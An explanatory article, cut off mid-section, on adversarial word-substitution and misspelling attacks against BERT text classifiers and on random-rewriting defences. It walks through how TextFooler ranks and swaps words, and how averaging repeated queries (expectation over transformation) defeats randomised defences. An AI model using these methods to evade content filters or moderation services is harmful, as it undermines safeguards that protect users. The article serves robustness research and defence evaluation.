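# Adaptive attacks on randomised text classifiers: what tests on SST-2, IMDB, MR and MNLI show

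## What is tested when a text classifier is attacked?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers can also return a probability for each category, such as 96% positive and 4% negative for a film review.

Small edits can make text classifiers fail. If a few words of a favourable review are replaced with near-synonyms, a classifier that labelled the original correctly may label the edited version unfavourable, though a human reader would still see praise. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. Some defences rewrite every suspicious input at random, for instance with synonyms, before it is classified. An attacker who learns from the classifier's outputs then gets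 unreliable feedback.

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a randomising defence survives an attacker who knows about it and plans accordingly. Wang, Bao and colleagues built the defence around a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a pre-trained language model, and attacked it on SST-2, MR, IMDB and MNLI, four standard collections of English text. Readers need some vocabulary and some idea of what the attacks do to interpret the results.

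### Accuracy before and after

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a definition that most of this literature shares. Write F for the classifier, X for the original text and X′ for the altered one. Then X′ is an adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning and ε is the lowest closeness that the rules allow. Researchers usually compute Sim with a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can compare them.

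Original accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share it still labels correctly once the attacker has altered them, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts that the attacker turns into errors. Texts that the classifier got wrong from the start need no attack and stay wrong, which gives a simple relation:

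after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

On MR, a collection of film-review sentences, Wang and colleagues' undefended BERT labels 86.2% of sentences correctly. TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, succeeds on 80.4% of those, so BERT still labels 16.9% of all the sentences correctly under attack (86.2 × 0.196). The same calculation reproduces ten of the twelve undefended results that Wang and colleagues report for three attacks on four collections. The other two, both on MNLI, are off by less than a percentage point.

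These numbers vary with the set-up, so they are less precise than their decimal places suggest. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) also reports a fall from 86.2% to 16.9%, but it comes from the same research group. Jin and colleagues, who devised TextFooler, reported a fall from 86.0% to 11.5%, or to 6.2% when they dropped the check on sentence meaning. Two groups can therefore run an attack of the same name on the same kind of model and get results about five points apart.

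After-attack accuracy can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text, the quantity of interest is the share of texts that no permitted change can turn into an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that average performance is easy to estimate by sampling, while worst-case performance is usually intractable to compute exactly. After-attack accuracy is used as an estimate instead. Because an attack is a search that can miss successful changes, it can overestimate this share but not underestimate it. A high figure may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak.

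### The four collections

Pang and Lee (2005) introduced MR in *Seeing stars*. They downloaded 10,662 snippets, most of them a single sentence, from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and labelled each one positive or negative to match the review it came from.

SST-2 is built from the same snippets as MR. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues split them into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate the sentiment of each (*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, 2013). SST-2 is the version with two labels, positive and negative, and is part of *GLUE* (2018), a suite of tests for language understanding. MR and SST-2 differ in their labels and in the amount of training data (about 9,000 items for MR and 67,000 for SST-2). But because they share a pool of sentences, a result that holds on both is weaker confirmation than one that holds on two independent collections.

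IMDB is also about films, but its items are whole reviews, averaging about 215 words. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative.

Each item in MNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of writing and speech, including government reports and telephone calls, and paid people to write the hypotheses, which gave 433,000 pairs. The labels are less clear-cut than sentiment labels. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from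 dairy", the official label is neutral, but one of the four people who checked it chose entailment. Wang and colleagues alter only the hypothesis.

Their results for BERT without any defence look like this. BertAttack is a second word-swapping attack.

| Collection | Average words in the attacked text | Original accuracy | After TextFooler | After BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 11.8% |
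| MR | 20 | 86.2% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
| IMDB | 215 | 92.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| MNLI | 11 | 84.0% | 11.3% | 9.5% |

### How the attacks search

TextFooler works in two stages. It first finds out which words the classifier relies on. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier, and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of word *i* = score(whole text) − score(text without word *i*)

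If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance. It then sorts the words by importance and discards stop words such as "the" and "when".

In the second stage, TextFooler goes down that list and collects up to 50 of the nearest synonyms for each word, using existing word vectors tuned to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much by the encoder's measure, then tries the rest. If any of them flips the label, it takes the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

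Here is a run on a five-word review, with invented scores. The classifier answers "positive" whenever the score is above 0.5.

| Stage | Text sent to the classifier | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A charming and funny film | 0.96 |
| Rank the words | charming and funny film | 0.96 |
| | A and funny film | 0.71 |
| | A charming funny film | 0.95 |
| | A charming and film | 0.60 |
| | A charming and funny | 0.94 |
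| Replace "funny" | A charming and amusing film | 0.90 |
| | A charming and humorous film | 0.83 |
| | A charming and comical film | 0.74 |
| Replace "charming" | A delightful and comical film | 0.70 |
| | A cute and comical film | 0.58 |
| | A quaint and comical film | 0.46 |

"Funny" matters most (a fall of 0.36), then "charming" (0.25), then "film" (0.02). No substitute for "funny" flips the label, so the attack keeps "comical" and moves on to "charming". Replacing that with "quaint" brings the score under 0.5, and the search ends after twelve queries. TextFooler is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available and never goes back. It therefore does not test whether "amusing" together with some other word might have worked with less damage to the meaning.

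*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced BertAttack, which has the same structure. It ranks words by replacing each one with a blank instead of deleting it. It gets substitutes from a second copy of BERT, which was originally trained to guess missing words from their context. The attack leaves the original word visible at this step so that BERT's guesses stay closer to its meaning. If the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, BERT could just as well propose "dog". BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

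Wang and colleagues describe both attacks a little differently. They say that TextFooler takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built thesaurus, and that BertAttack hides the word before generating replacements. They may have run variants of the attacks or summarised them loosely.

Ranking the words makes an attack more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random order and kept the share of changed words fixed, accuracy on MR after the attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in a similar comparison with BertAttack on MNLI (20.2% against 7.9%), but they let the attack change more words to make up for the random order (12.2% instead of 8.8%). An attacker who starts with the wrong words can partly recover by changing more words, if the rules permit it.

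*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes a third attack, DeepWordBug. It also ranks the words first, but then misspells the important ones, turning "heart" into "herat", so that a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats them as unknown.

### What length does for an attacker

Longer texts take more queries to attack. If every word has up to 50 substitutes, a greedy attacker needs up to about 50 queries per word, or 1,000 for a 20-word sentence and 10,750 for a 215-word review. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set their query limit at this product of substitutes per word and text length. In practice, attacks use far fewer queries, because filters remove many candidates and the search stops as soon as the predicted label changes. Against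 BERT, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries per MR sentence, 1,134 per IMDB review and 78 per MNLI hypothesis.

Longer texts give an attacker far more possible changes. If the rules allow changes to a tenth of the words, the attacker can choose two positions in a 20-word sentence in 190 ways. In a 215-word review, the attacker can choose 21 positions in more than 10²⁸ ways, even before choosing synonyms. The classification of a long review also tends to depend on a few words. Socher and colleagues noted that even classifiers that ignore word order do well on long documents, because a few strong words such as "awesome" reveal the sentiment. An attacker who finds those words can leave the rest alone. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in MR sentences, about three out of 20, but only 6.1% in IMDB reviews, about 13 out of 215. The altered IMDB reviews also stayed closer to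 their originals, scoring 0.86 on the encoder's scale against 0.65 for MR.

Yet the MNLI hypotheses, the shortest texts in the first table, ended with the lowest accuracy. When Li and colleagues attacked the two halves of the MNLI pairs separately, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.6% by altering hypotheses but only to 25.3% by altering premises, which are about twice as long. A test that alters only hypotheses is therefore easier for the attacker, probably because hypotheses contain little padding and nearly every word in them affects the answer.

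### Does the meaning survive?

An altered text only counts as an adversarial example if its correct label has not changed, and the automatic checks enforce this imperfectly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a sentence praises a film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance". TextFooler changed this phrase to "easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad", while DeepWordBug only misspelled "blend" as "blsend".

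Human judgements show roughly how often these attacks change a text's correct label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered MR sentences, and their labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time. For BertAttack, Li and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. With samples of 100, these figures are approximate, but the MNLI drop is too large to ignore. Changing one word in an MNLI example can change the correct answer. If the premise mentions a running kid, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. A classifier that changes its answer in such a case is correct, but the metric still counts the attack as successful. After-attack accuracy on MNLI therefore makes BERT look more fragile than it is, while the greedy search biases the figure the other way,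 and the net effect can't be determined from the accuracy alone.

### What the attacker knows

Every attack also needs some access to its target. A hard-label attacker sees only the category that the classifier chooses. A score-based attacker also sees the probabilities, which TextFooler, BertAttack and DeepWordBug need to rank words, as in the worked example. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can calculate from its internals which words matter, instead of deleting them one by one. Gao and colleagues consider query-only access more realistic, since companies often keep their models on their own servers. Their example is Google's Perspective, a service anyone can query to rate how toxic a comment is.

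An attacker who sees only scores may still know that the system swaps random synonyms into its inputs, and that knowledge changes how a sensible attacker proceeds. Suppose the defence makes the scores in the worked example vary randomly, so that deleting "film" happens to look more damaging than deleting "funny". An attacker who is unaware of the randomness trusts the scores and starts with the wrong word, while one who knows about it can send the same text several times and average the scores.

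Carlini and colleagues argue that a test should assume the attacker knows the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works, and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random draws qualify as such secrets. The defender may keep secret which synonyms the system picks for a given input, but must assume that the attacker knows how it picks them. A single fixed random quantity added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing expected and observed outputs. On this view, a trial against attackers who do not know the defence is a bare minimum and has "very limited utility" as evidence. Existing attacks were developed against existing systems, so a new defence may defeat them merely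 because it is unfamiliar.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the agreed rules of access. But including an adaptive attack does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, because each defence required an attack carefully tailored to it.

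## How does random rewriting protect a classifier?

An attacker needs to know which words a defence may change, and when, to tailor an attack to it. Wang and colleagues' defence has three parts: a random rewriter, a detector that picks out the texts to rewrite, and a classifier trained to handle rewritten text.

### Four ways to rewrite a sentence

Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of rewriting and illustrated them all with one review sentence about a "gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India" that "exquisitely blends music, dance, song ...".

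Synonym substitution picks 25% of the words at random and swaps each for a random synonym. In the example, "gorgeous" becomes "wonderful", "music" becomes "euphony" and "drama" becomes "theatre". A second run on the same sentence would probably change other words.

Adverb insertion puts random adverbs in front of verbs. The adverbs come from a neutral list, so they should not affect the sentiment. In the example, the film "exquisitely newly blends" its ingredients. This method leaves every existing word in place, including any that an attacker has planted, so it can only change the context around them.

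Masked-word prediction hides part of the sentence and uses a language model to fill the gap with words that fit, which need not be synonyms of the originals. In the example, "India" became "China", and the list of attractions became "music, drama, drama, and romantic drama". Changing the country doesn't change the sentiment of a film review, but it could easily change the correct answer in MNLI.

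Back translation translates the sentence into another language and back. It returned "a beautiful, spirited musical" that "combines music, dance, singing and high drama in an exquisite way". This is the most thorough and most fluent of the four rewritings.

A spelling checker runs before each of the four rewritings and probably provides most of the protection against DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack. On SST-2, accuracy on finished DeepWordBug examples rises from 19.8% to between 68% and 72%, whichever rewriting follows the checker.

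Rewriting also lowers accuracy on texts that nobody has attacked. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy falls from 92.6% to 91.5% with back translation, 90.5% with synonyms, 89.5% with adverbs and 86.2% with masked-word prediction. Training the classifier on rewritten copies as well as the originals recovers some of the loss, raising accuracy with synonyms to 91.8%.

How much rewriting harms a classifier's performance depends on the task. A favourable review usually stays favourable when reworded, but some labels depend on the wording itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a test of paraphrasing as a defence for detectors of AI-written text. The experimenters paraphrased each document five times and scored the paraphrases instead of the original. Paraphrasing removed the traces of authorship that the detector relied on, so its ability to separate human from machine writing fell from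 0.95 to 0.81 on unattacked text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

### Rewriting only the suspicious texts

Wang and colleagues chose synonym substitution for their full system, because it held up best when the attacker could query the rewriting classifier during the search. To spare ordinary users the loss of accuracy, they added an anomaly detector. The system handles each text in three steps:

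1. The detector estimates the probability that someone has tampered with the text.
2. If the detector classes the text as tampered with, the rewriter replaces a random 25% of its words with synonyms. Otherwise the text stays as it is.
3. The classifier labels the resulting text.

The detector is a second copy of BERT. Wang and colleagues trained it on original texts from all four collections and on adversarial examples from four attacks: TextFooler, BertAttack, DeepWordBug and SCPN (which paraphrases whole sentences). Nearly all of its estimates are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

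In tests that each used 500 altered and 500 original texts, the detector missed between 10% and 18% of TextFooler's examples, depending on the dataset, and between 12% and 25% of BertAttack's. The published precision and recall imply that it also wrongly flagged about 13% of the original texts in MNLI, up to 9% in SST-2, and no more than about 5% in MR and IMDB.

A false alarm does little harm, since the classifier was trained on rewritten text and usually still labels it correctly. A miss is more serious, because the text reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker wrote it. The detector also affects what an attacker learns during the search, because only flagged queries get scores that vary from one submission to the next.

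### ADFAR, the earlier version

A year earlier, the same research group had published a similar defence called ADFAR (Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization). Bao and colleagues started from the observation that word-swapping attacks tend to replace words with rarer synonyms, while models such as BERT are more reliable on common words. Their rewriter therefore targets rare words and replaces them with common ones. For a text of *n* words and a substitution ratio *r*, it works like this:

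1. Select every rare word, meaning one with a count below 200 in a standard frequency list. About 5,500 of the 50,000 words on the list qualify.
2. Add other words at random until the selection contains *n* × *r* words.
3. Drop any stop words from the selection.
4. For each remaining word, find the 20 closest synonyms, keep the 10 most common of them, and substitute one at random.

(The printed pseudocode draws from all 20 synonyms in the last step, but the description beside it implies the 10 common ones.)

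With a ratio of 30%, the algorithm selects six words from a 20-word sentence. If two words in the sentence are rare, it always selects those and picks the other four at random. With ten possible synonyms for each word, a single choice of six words allows a million rewritings, so an attacker will hardly ever see the same one twice. The results can be clumsy, as in a published example that describes a film that "is as thinking provoking as it is funny, scary and gloomy".

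Bao and colleagues used a ratio of 25% for the training copies, to avoid too much noise, and 30% at test time, because they reasoned that more randomness would confuse the attack more. But when they raised the ratio from 5% to 50%, after-attack accuracy peaked at 30%, while original accuracy fell. Beyond 30%, the damage to the text presumably outweighs the extra confusion.

ADFAR's detector is an extra output on the classifier's own BERT, so the system needs no second model. ADFAR takes 18.1 milliseconds per MR sentence, compared with 15.7 for BERT alone. It also differs from the later system in training its classifier partly on adversarial examples made with TextFooler.

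To find out how much each part contributes, Bao and colleagues added them one at a time and attacked each version with TextFooler:

| Version | MR, original | MR, after attack | SST-2, original | SST-2, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| + training on adversarial examples | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| + random rewriting of every input | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
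| + detector (full ADFAR) | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Random rewriting makes by far the largest difference, adding 38 points of accuracy under attack on MR and 34 on SST-2. The detector then raises original accuracy by less than two points on each collection, to about the level of plain BERT, but lowers accuracy under attack by seven to nine points. TextFooler's success rate rises from 14% to 24% on MR and from 9% to 20% on SST-2. The phrase "Without Performance Sacrifice" in the study's title is fair for ordinary inputs, but on attacked inputs the detector loses part of the gain from rewriting.

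The later system shows the same trade-off. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on text rewritten with synonyms and rewrote every SST-2 input this way, its accuracy was 77.2% under TextFooler and 69.6% under BertAttack. With the detector in place, accuracy was lower, at 72.3% and 65.1%.

### Undoing changes and corrupting feedback

Wang and colleagues say randomness should help because it can undo the attacker's changes and can also corrupt the feedback that guides the attacker's search. Both effects raise after-attack accuracy, but they protect the classifier in very different ways.

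Random rewriting can undo an attack's changes. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label flips, so most of its results are only just misclassified. The worked example in the previous section ended with "A quaint and comical film", at a score of 0.46. If the rewriter happens to replace "quaint" with "lovely", the score may well rise back above 0.5. The rewriter only has to remove the word that lowered the score, not restore the original word, "charming".

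The chance that random rewriting replaces at least one of the attacker's changes depends on how many words the attacker has changed. If the rewriter replaces a random quarter of the words, TextFooler's three or so changes to an MR sentence have about a 42% chance (0.75³) of all surviving. For the 13 or so changes in an IMDB review, the chance is only 2%. These figures do not translate directly into accuracy, because some of the replacements will be just as harmful as the words they replace. They do suggest that undoing the attacker's changes should work better on long texts.

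Corrupted feedback works earlier, while the attacker is still searching. With random rewriting, the two scores that TextFooler compares to rank a word come from two different rewritings, so part of the difference between them is noise. Suppose the noise in each score is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the true importance of two words differs by Δ, the attack ranks them in the wrong order with probability

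P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the worked example, "funny" and "charming" differed in importance by 0.11. If σ is 0.1, the attack gets their order wrong 22% of the time. The choice between synonyms suffers more, because synonyms often have similar effects. Two candidates whose true scores differ by 0.02 come out in the wrong order 44% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Some defences rely on this effect alone, such as AdvFooler, which Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built by adding noise to the classifier's hidden layers instead of to the text.

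An attacker who averages the scores of enough repeated queries should be able to remove the protection that comes from corrupted feedback, but not the protection that comes from undoing. Undoing makes the classifier harder to fool because, however accurate the attacker's measurements are, the final text still has to work after a fresh rewriting, and for some inputs there may be no such text within the rules. If a defence works mainly by corrupting feedback, the adversarial examples still exist and the attack has merely failed to find them.

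Results for back translation suggest that a defence can undo an attacker's changes without making it harder to find new ones that work. Applied to finished TextFooler examples from SST-2, back translation raised accuracy to 76.6%. But when TextFooler searched against the classifier with back translation in place, accuracy was 36.0%, about the same as with no defence (36.2%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the translator being a neural network, and so open to attack itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the translator gave the same output for the same input, as translation programs usually do, so the attacker got steady feedback and could look for changes that survived translation. Synonym substitution kept accuracy at 74.5% in the same kind of live test. If the simpler explanation is right, a good part of that figure may come from noise in the attacker's feedback.

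### Protection under ordinary attacks

Wang and colleagues report these results for the full system, with both the detector and synonym substitution, against attacks not adapted to the defence. The figures with the defence are averages of three runs.

| Collection | Original accuracy, without → with defence | After TextFooler | After BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.6% → 92.4% | 36.2% → 72.3% | 11.8% → 65.1% |
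| MR | 86.2% → 86.4% | 16.9% → 66.2% | 13.2% → 60.5% |
| IMDB | 92.4% → 92.3% | 12.4% → 89.2% | 11.6% → 85.4% |
| MNLI | 84.0% → 82.7% | 11.3% → 68.1% | 9.5% → 66.5% |

The defence barely lowers accuracy on the original text except on MNLI, where the detector raises the most false alarms. ADFAR had done about equally well against TextFooler, with 66.0% on MR, 89.2% on IMDB and 67.8% on MNLI. On SST-2, Bao and colleagues report 75.6% in their main results and 73.8% in the part-by-part comparison above, so a difference of a point or two between the systems means little.

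The IMDB results stand out because TextFooler succeeded on 87% of the reviews that plain BERT had classified correctly, but on only 3% with the defence in place. This may be because long reviews give the rewriter more chances to undo a change, as the calculation above suggests. But TextFooler also needs more queries to attack a long review, and each noisy answer can mislead it. The accuracy figure is compatible with either explanation.

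Other attacks damaged the defended system more than TextFooler did, though none of the attacks was adaptive. DeepWordBug lowered accuracy to 56.3% on MR and 61.7% on SST-2. TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms, did the most damage on IMDB (77.4% accuracy) and MNLI (63.7%). The detector had not been trained on TextBugger examples.

### Other defences that randomise the input

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, had already replaced words with random synonyms, both in training and at test time. Their system has no detector and rewrites every input. They tested it on older kinds of neural network instead of BERT. On an LSTM, the defence raised IMDB accuracy under PWWS, a synonym-swapping attack, from 26.3% to 82.2%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 88.8% to 87.0%.

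Other defences, such as SAFER and RanMASK, which come with mathematical guarantees, classify many random versions of a text and take a vote. In *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, Swenor and Kalita (2022) made seven copies of every sentence in a review and five random changes to each copy. A change could be a spelling correction, a synonym or a deleted word. On 100 reviews altered by TextFooler, accuracy rose from 1% to 83.2%. They had made the altered reviews in advance, against an undefended model, so the attack never received feedback from the defence, and the gain can only reflect random changes undoing the attack's changes. The result may overstate even this effect, because the voting program may not have contained the model that TextFooler attacked. They measured an original accuracy of 80%, well below the 91% to 92% that others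 report for BERT on IMDB.

Sample Shielding classifies random subsets of a text instead of replacing words with synonyms. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, drew up to 100 subsets, each containing 30% of the text, and combined the classifier's predictions by vote. Since attacks alter few words, most subsets should contain few of the altered words. They assumed that an attacker tests changes on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the final text, because a website would detect hundreds of nearly identical queries.

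Rusert and Srinivasan ran the search in two ways. When TextFooler searched against a plain copy of BERT, the shielded classifier labelled 74.4% of the resulting IMDB reviews correctly. When it searched against a copy with the shield included, the figure was 80%, so the attacker who knew about the defence did worse. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests differed in the number of reviews and subsets, but the direction was the same for all 36 combinations of classifier, attack and collection. The researchers attribute the difference to misleading feedback from the shield.

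In the same experiment, the measured accuracy depends heavily on when the experimenter counts an attack as successful. Accuracy was 80% on texts that the attacker submitted afresh after the search, but only 18% on the attacker's own copy at the moment the search ended. Random defences produce this gap because a search gives the attacker many chances of a lucky draw. Suppose a harmless text has a 3% chance of getting the wrong label on each random draw. An attack that tries 50 such texts has a 78% chance of producing at least one error. It stops at the first error and records a success, even though the same text would get the correct label 97% of the time if submitted again. Wang and colleagues do not specify which of the two counts they used.

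The choice may help explain why ADFAR did so much worse when another group tested it. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, used the public toolkit TextAttack and set no limit on queries. TextFooler's attacks on ADFAR failed 17.5% of the time on MR, 19.5% on SST-2 and 10.5% on MNLI. Bao and colleagues' main results, converted to the same measure, are 76%, 82% and 82%. Part of the gap comes from a stronger attack, since undefended BERT also did worse in the later test (4.8% on SST-2, against 43% in Bao and colleagues' test). Wrong labels produced by chance in the random rewriting could account for some of the rest, if the toolkit stopped at the first wrong label and counted it as a success. Gupta and colleagues' own defence replaces the random rewriter with a language model trained to reverse an attacker's edits. It adds no deliberate noise, and 24.0% of TextFooler's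 attacks on SST-2 failed against it.

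## How is an adaptive attack on random rewriting built?

Wang and colleagues attacked their own defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from image classification that had already broken several randomised defences there. The attacker averages several of the randomised classifier's answers, because a single answer is noisy.

### Expectation over transformation

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number by a tiny amount. A white-box attacker can also calculate the gradient, a list of how fast the classifier's score changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. The resulting picture usually looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier labels it wrongly.

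Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised EOT for a problem that had nothing to do with defences. Adversarial pictures often stopped working once someone photographed them from a new angle or in different light. The researchers therefore searched for pictures that would work on average over all such changes. Write T for the range of possible changes with their probabilities, t for one change drawn from it, and y for the label the attacker wants. The attacker then chooses the altered picture x′ to maximise

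E[log P(y | t(x′))], with t drawn at random from T,

while keeping the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) small. E stands for the expected value, the average over all changes weighted by their probabilities.

To use gradients here, the attacker needs the gradient of an average. For any score f, it is the average of the individual gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

To see why, suppose there are *n* possible changes, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The expected score is *p*₁f(t₁(x)) + … + *p*ₙf(tₙ(x)). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities do not depend on x, so the gradient of the expected score is *p*₁∇f(t₁(x)) + … + *p*ₙ∇f(tₙ(x)), which is the expected gradient. For example, suppose two changes are equally likely, and brightening a pixel raises the score at a rate of 3 under the first and lowers it at a rate of 1 under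 the second. Brightening the pixel then raises the average score at a rate of 1, but an attacker who saw only the second change would move the pixel the wrong way.

Because of this identity, the attacker doesn't have to list all the possible changes. At each step, the attacker can draw a few new ones at random, average their gradients and use the result to adjust the picture. Each average is inexact, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

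Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and made 1,000 randomly changed versions of each finished picture. On average, 96.4% of these versions got the target label. For simulated three-dimensional objects, where the attack averaged over 40 views at a time, the figure was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed this way. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

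### How randomised image defences fared

A randomising defence deliberately makes random changes to the input, so the same method applies to it. T is then the defence's set of random changes, which a properly informed attacker knows.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, had proposed such a defence. It resizes each picture by a random amount and places it at a random position inside a frame of blank pixels, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues considered attackers who knew about the randomisation, but thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all the patterns at once, so they tested attacks against fixed patterns chosen in advance. The strongest left one standard network with 32.8% accuracy on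 pictures it had originally classified correctly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that EOT reduced that figure to 0.0%. The attack changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range, and it counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. The earlier attack had overfitted, so its pictures worked on the patterns used to make them but not on new ones. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so its pictures cannot be fitted to just a few.

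The number of possible rewritings turned out to be a poor measure of security. An attacker can average the classifier's scores over random rewritings, and the precision of that average depends on how many are drawn and how much the scores vary, not on how many exist. The million rewritings that ADFAR can produce from one choice of six words therefore don't prevent the attack by themselves.

Accuracy also fell to 0% for two other randomised defences in the same study. One was a set of image transformations. The best of these had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' own tests, and the designers thought it was particularly important that the attacker didn't know the random draws. The other, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units inside the network. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single step along one noisy gradient. A longer attack that averaged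 ten gradients at every step cut accuracy to 9% for small changes and 0% for changes twice as large.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three randomised image defences against EOT and a related gradient technique, and all three failed. With more randomness, the attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the image. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomisation could still be useful where an attacker has little time or can make only small changes.

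But EOT does not defeat every random defence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, attacked a speech recogniser that adds noise to recordings and combines several transcriptions by vote. Their attacks averaged 16 gradients per step, but still needed distortions ten times larger than without the defence to get even part of the attacker's chosen sentence transcribed. Averaging had already corrected for misleading feedback, so the remaining protection presumably came from the system being harder to fool.

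### Averaging without gradients

An attacker can't apply the gradient method directly to a sentence, because a word like "comical" can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. Some text attacks get round this by taking gradients with respect to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Wang and colleagues limited the attacker to the model's scores, so it had no gradients to average.

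Score-based attacks on images are a closer model. They estimate the effect of a change by comparing the picture's scores with and without it. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a defence that makes both scores unreliable by adding fresh random noise to every submitted picture. Their adaptive attacker submits each picture M times and averages the scores.

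They concluded that this helps the attacker only to a limited extent. In their analysis, the defence's strength depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's trial changes. When the two were equal and small, one of the attacks they tested almost never failed. An attacker can therefore get a clearer signal by making larger trial changes, but only up to a point, because large changes are a poor guide to the effect of small ones. For another type of attack, raising the size of the trial changes from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

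Papers disagree about how practical averaging is. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) says an attacker can average out noise in theory, but calls this impractical because each estimate takes so many repeated queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a direct test in which the attacker averaged M = 5 or M = 10 queries per estimate. Averaging weakened the randomised defence even when the attacker had no more queries than before and so could make only a fifth or a tenth as many changes. The defence still gave some protection.

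An attacker who tests words has an advantage over one who tests faint pixel patterns, because deleting an important word can move the score by several tenths, which is easy to detect despite moderate noise. Swapping a word for a synonym often moves the score much less.

### The averaging attack on text

In Wang and colleagues' version, the attacker makes *k* randomised copies of each candidate sentence, with *k* set to 5, using the same kind of random synonym substitution as the defence. The attacker then submits the copies and uses their mean score as the candidate's score.

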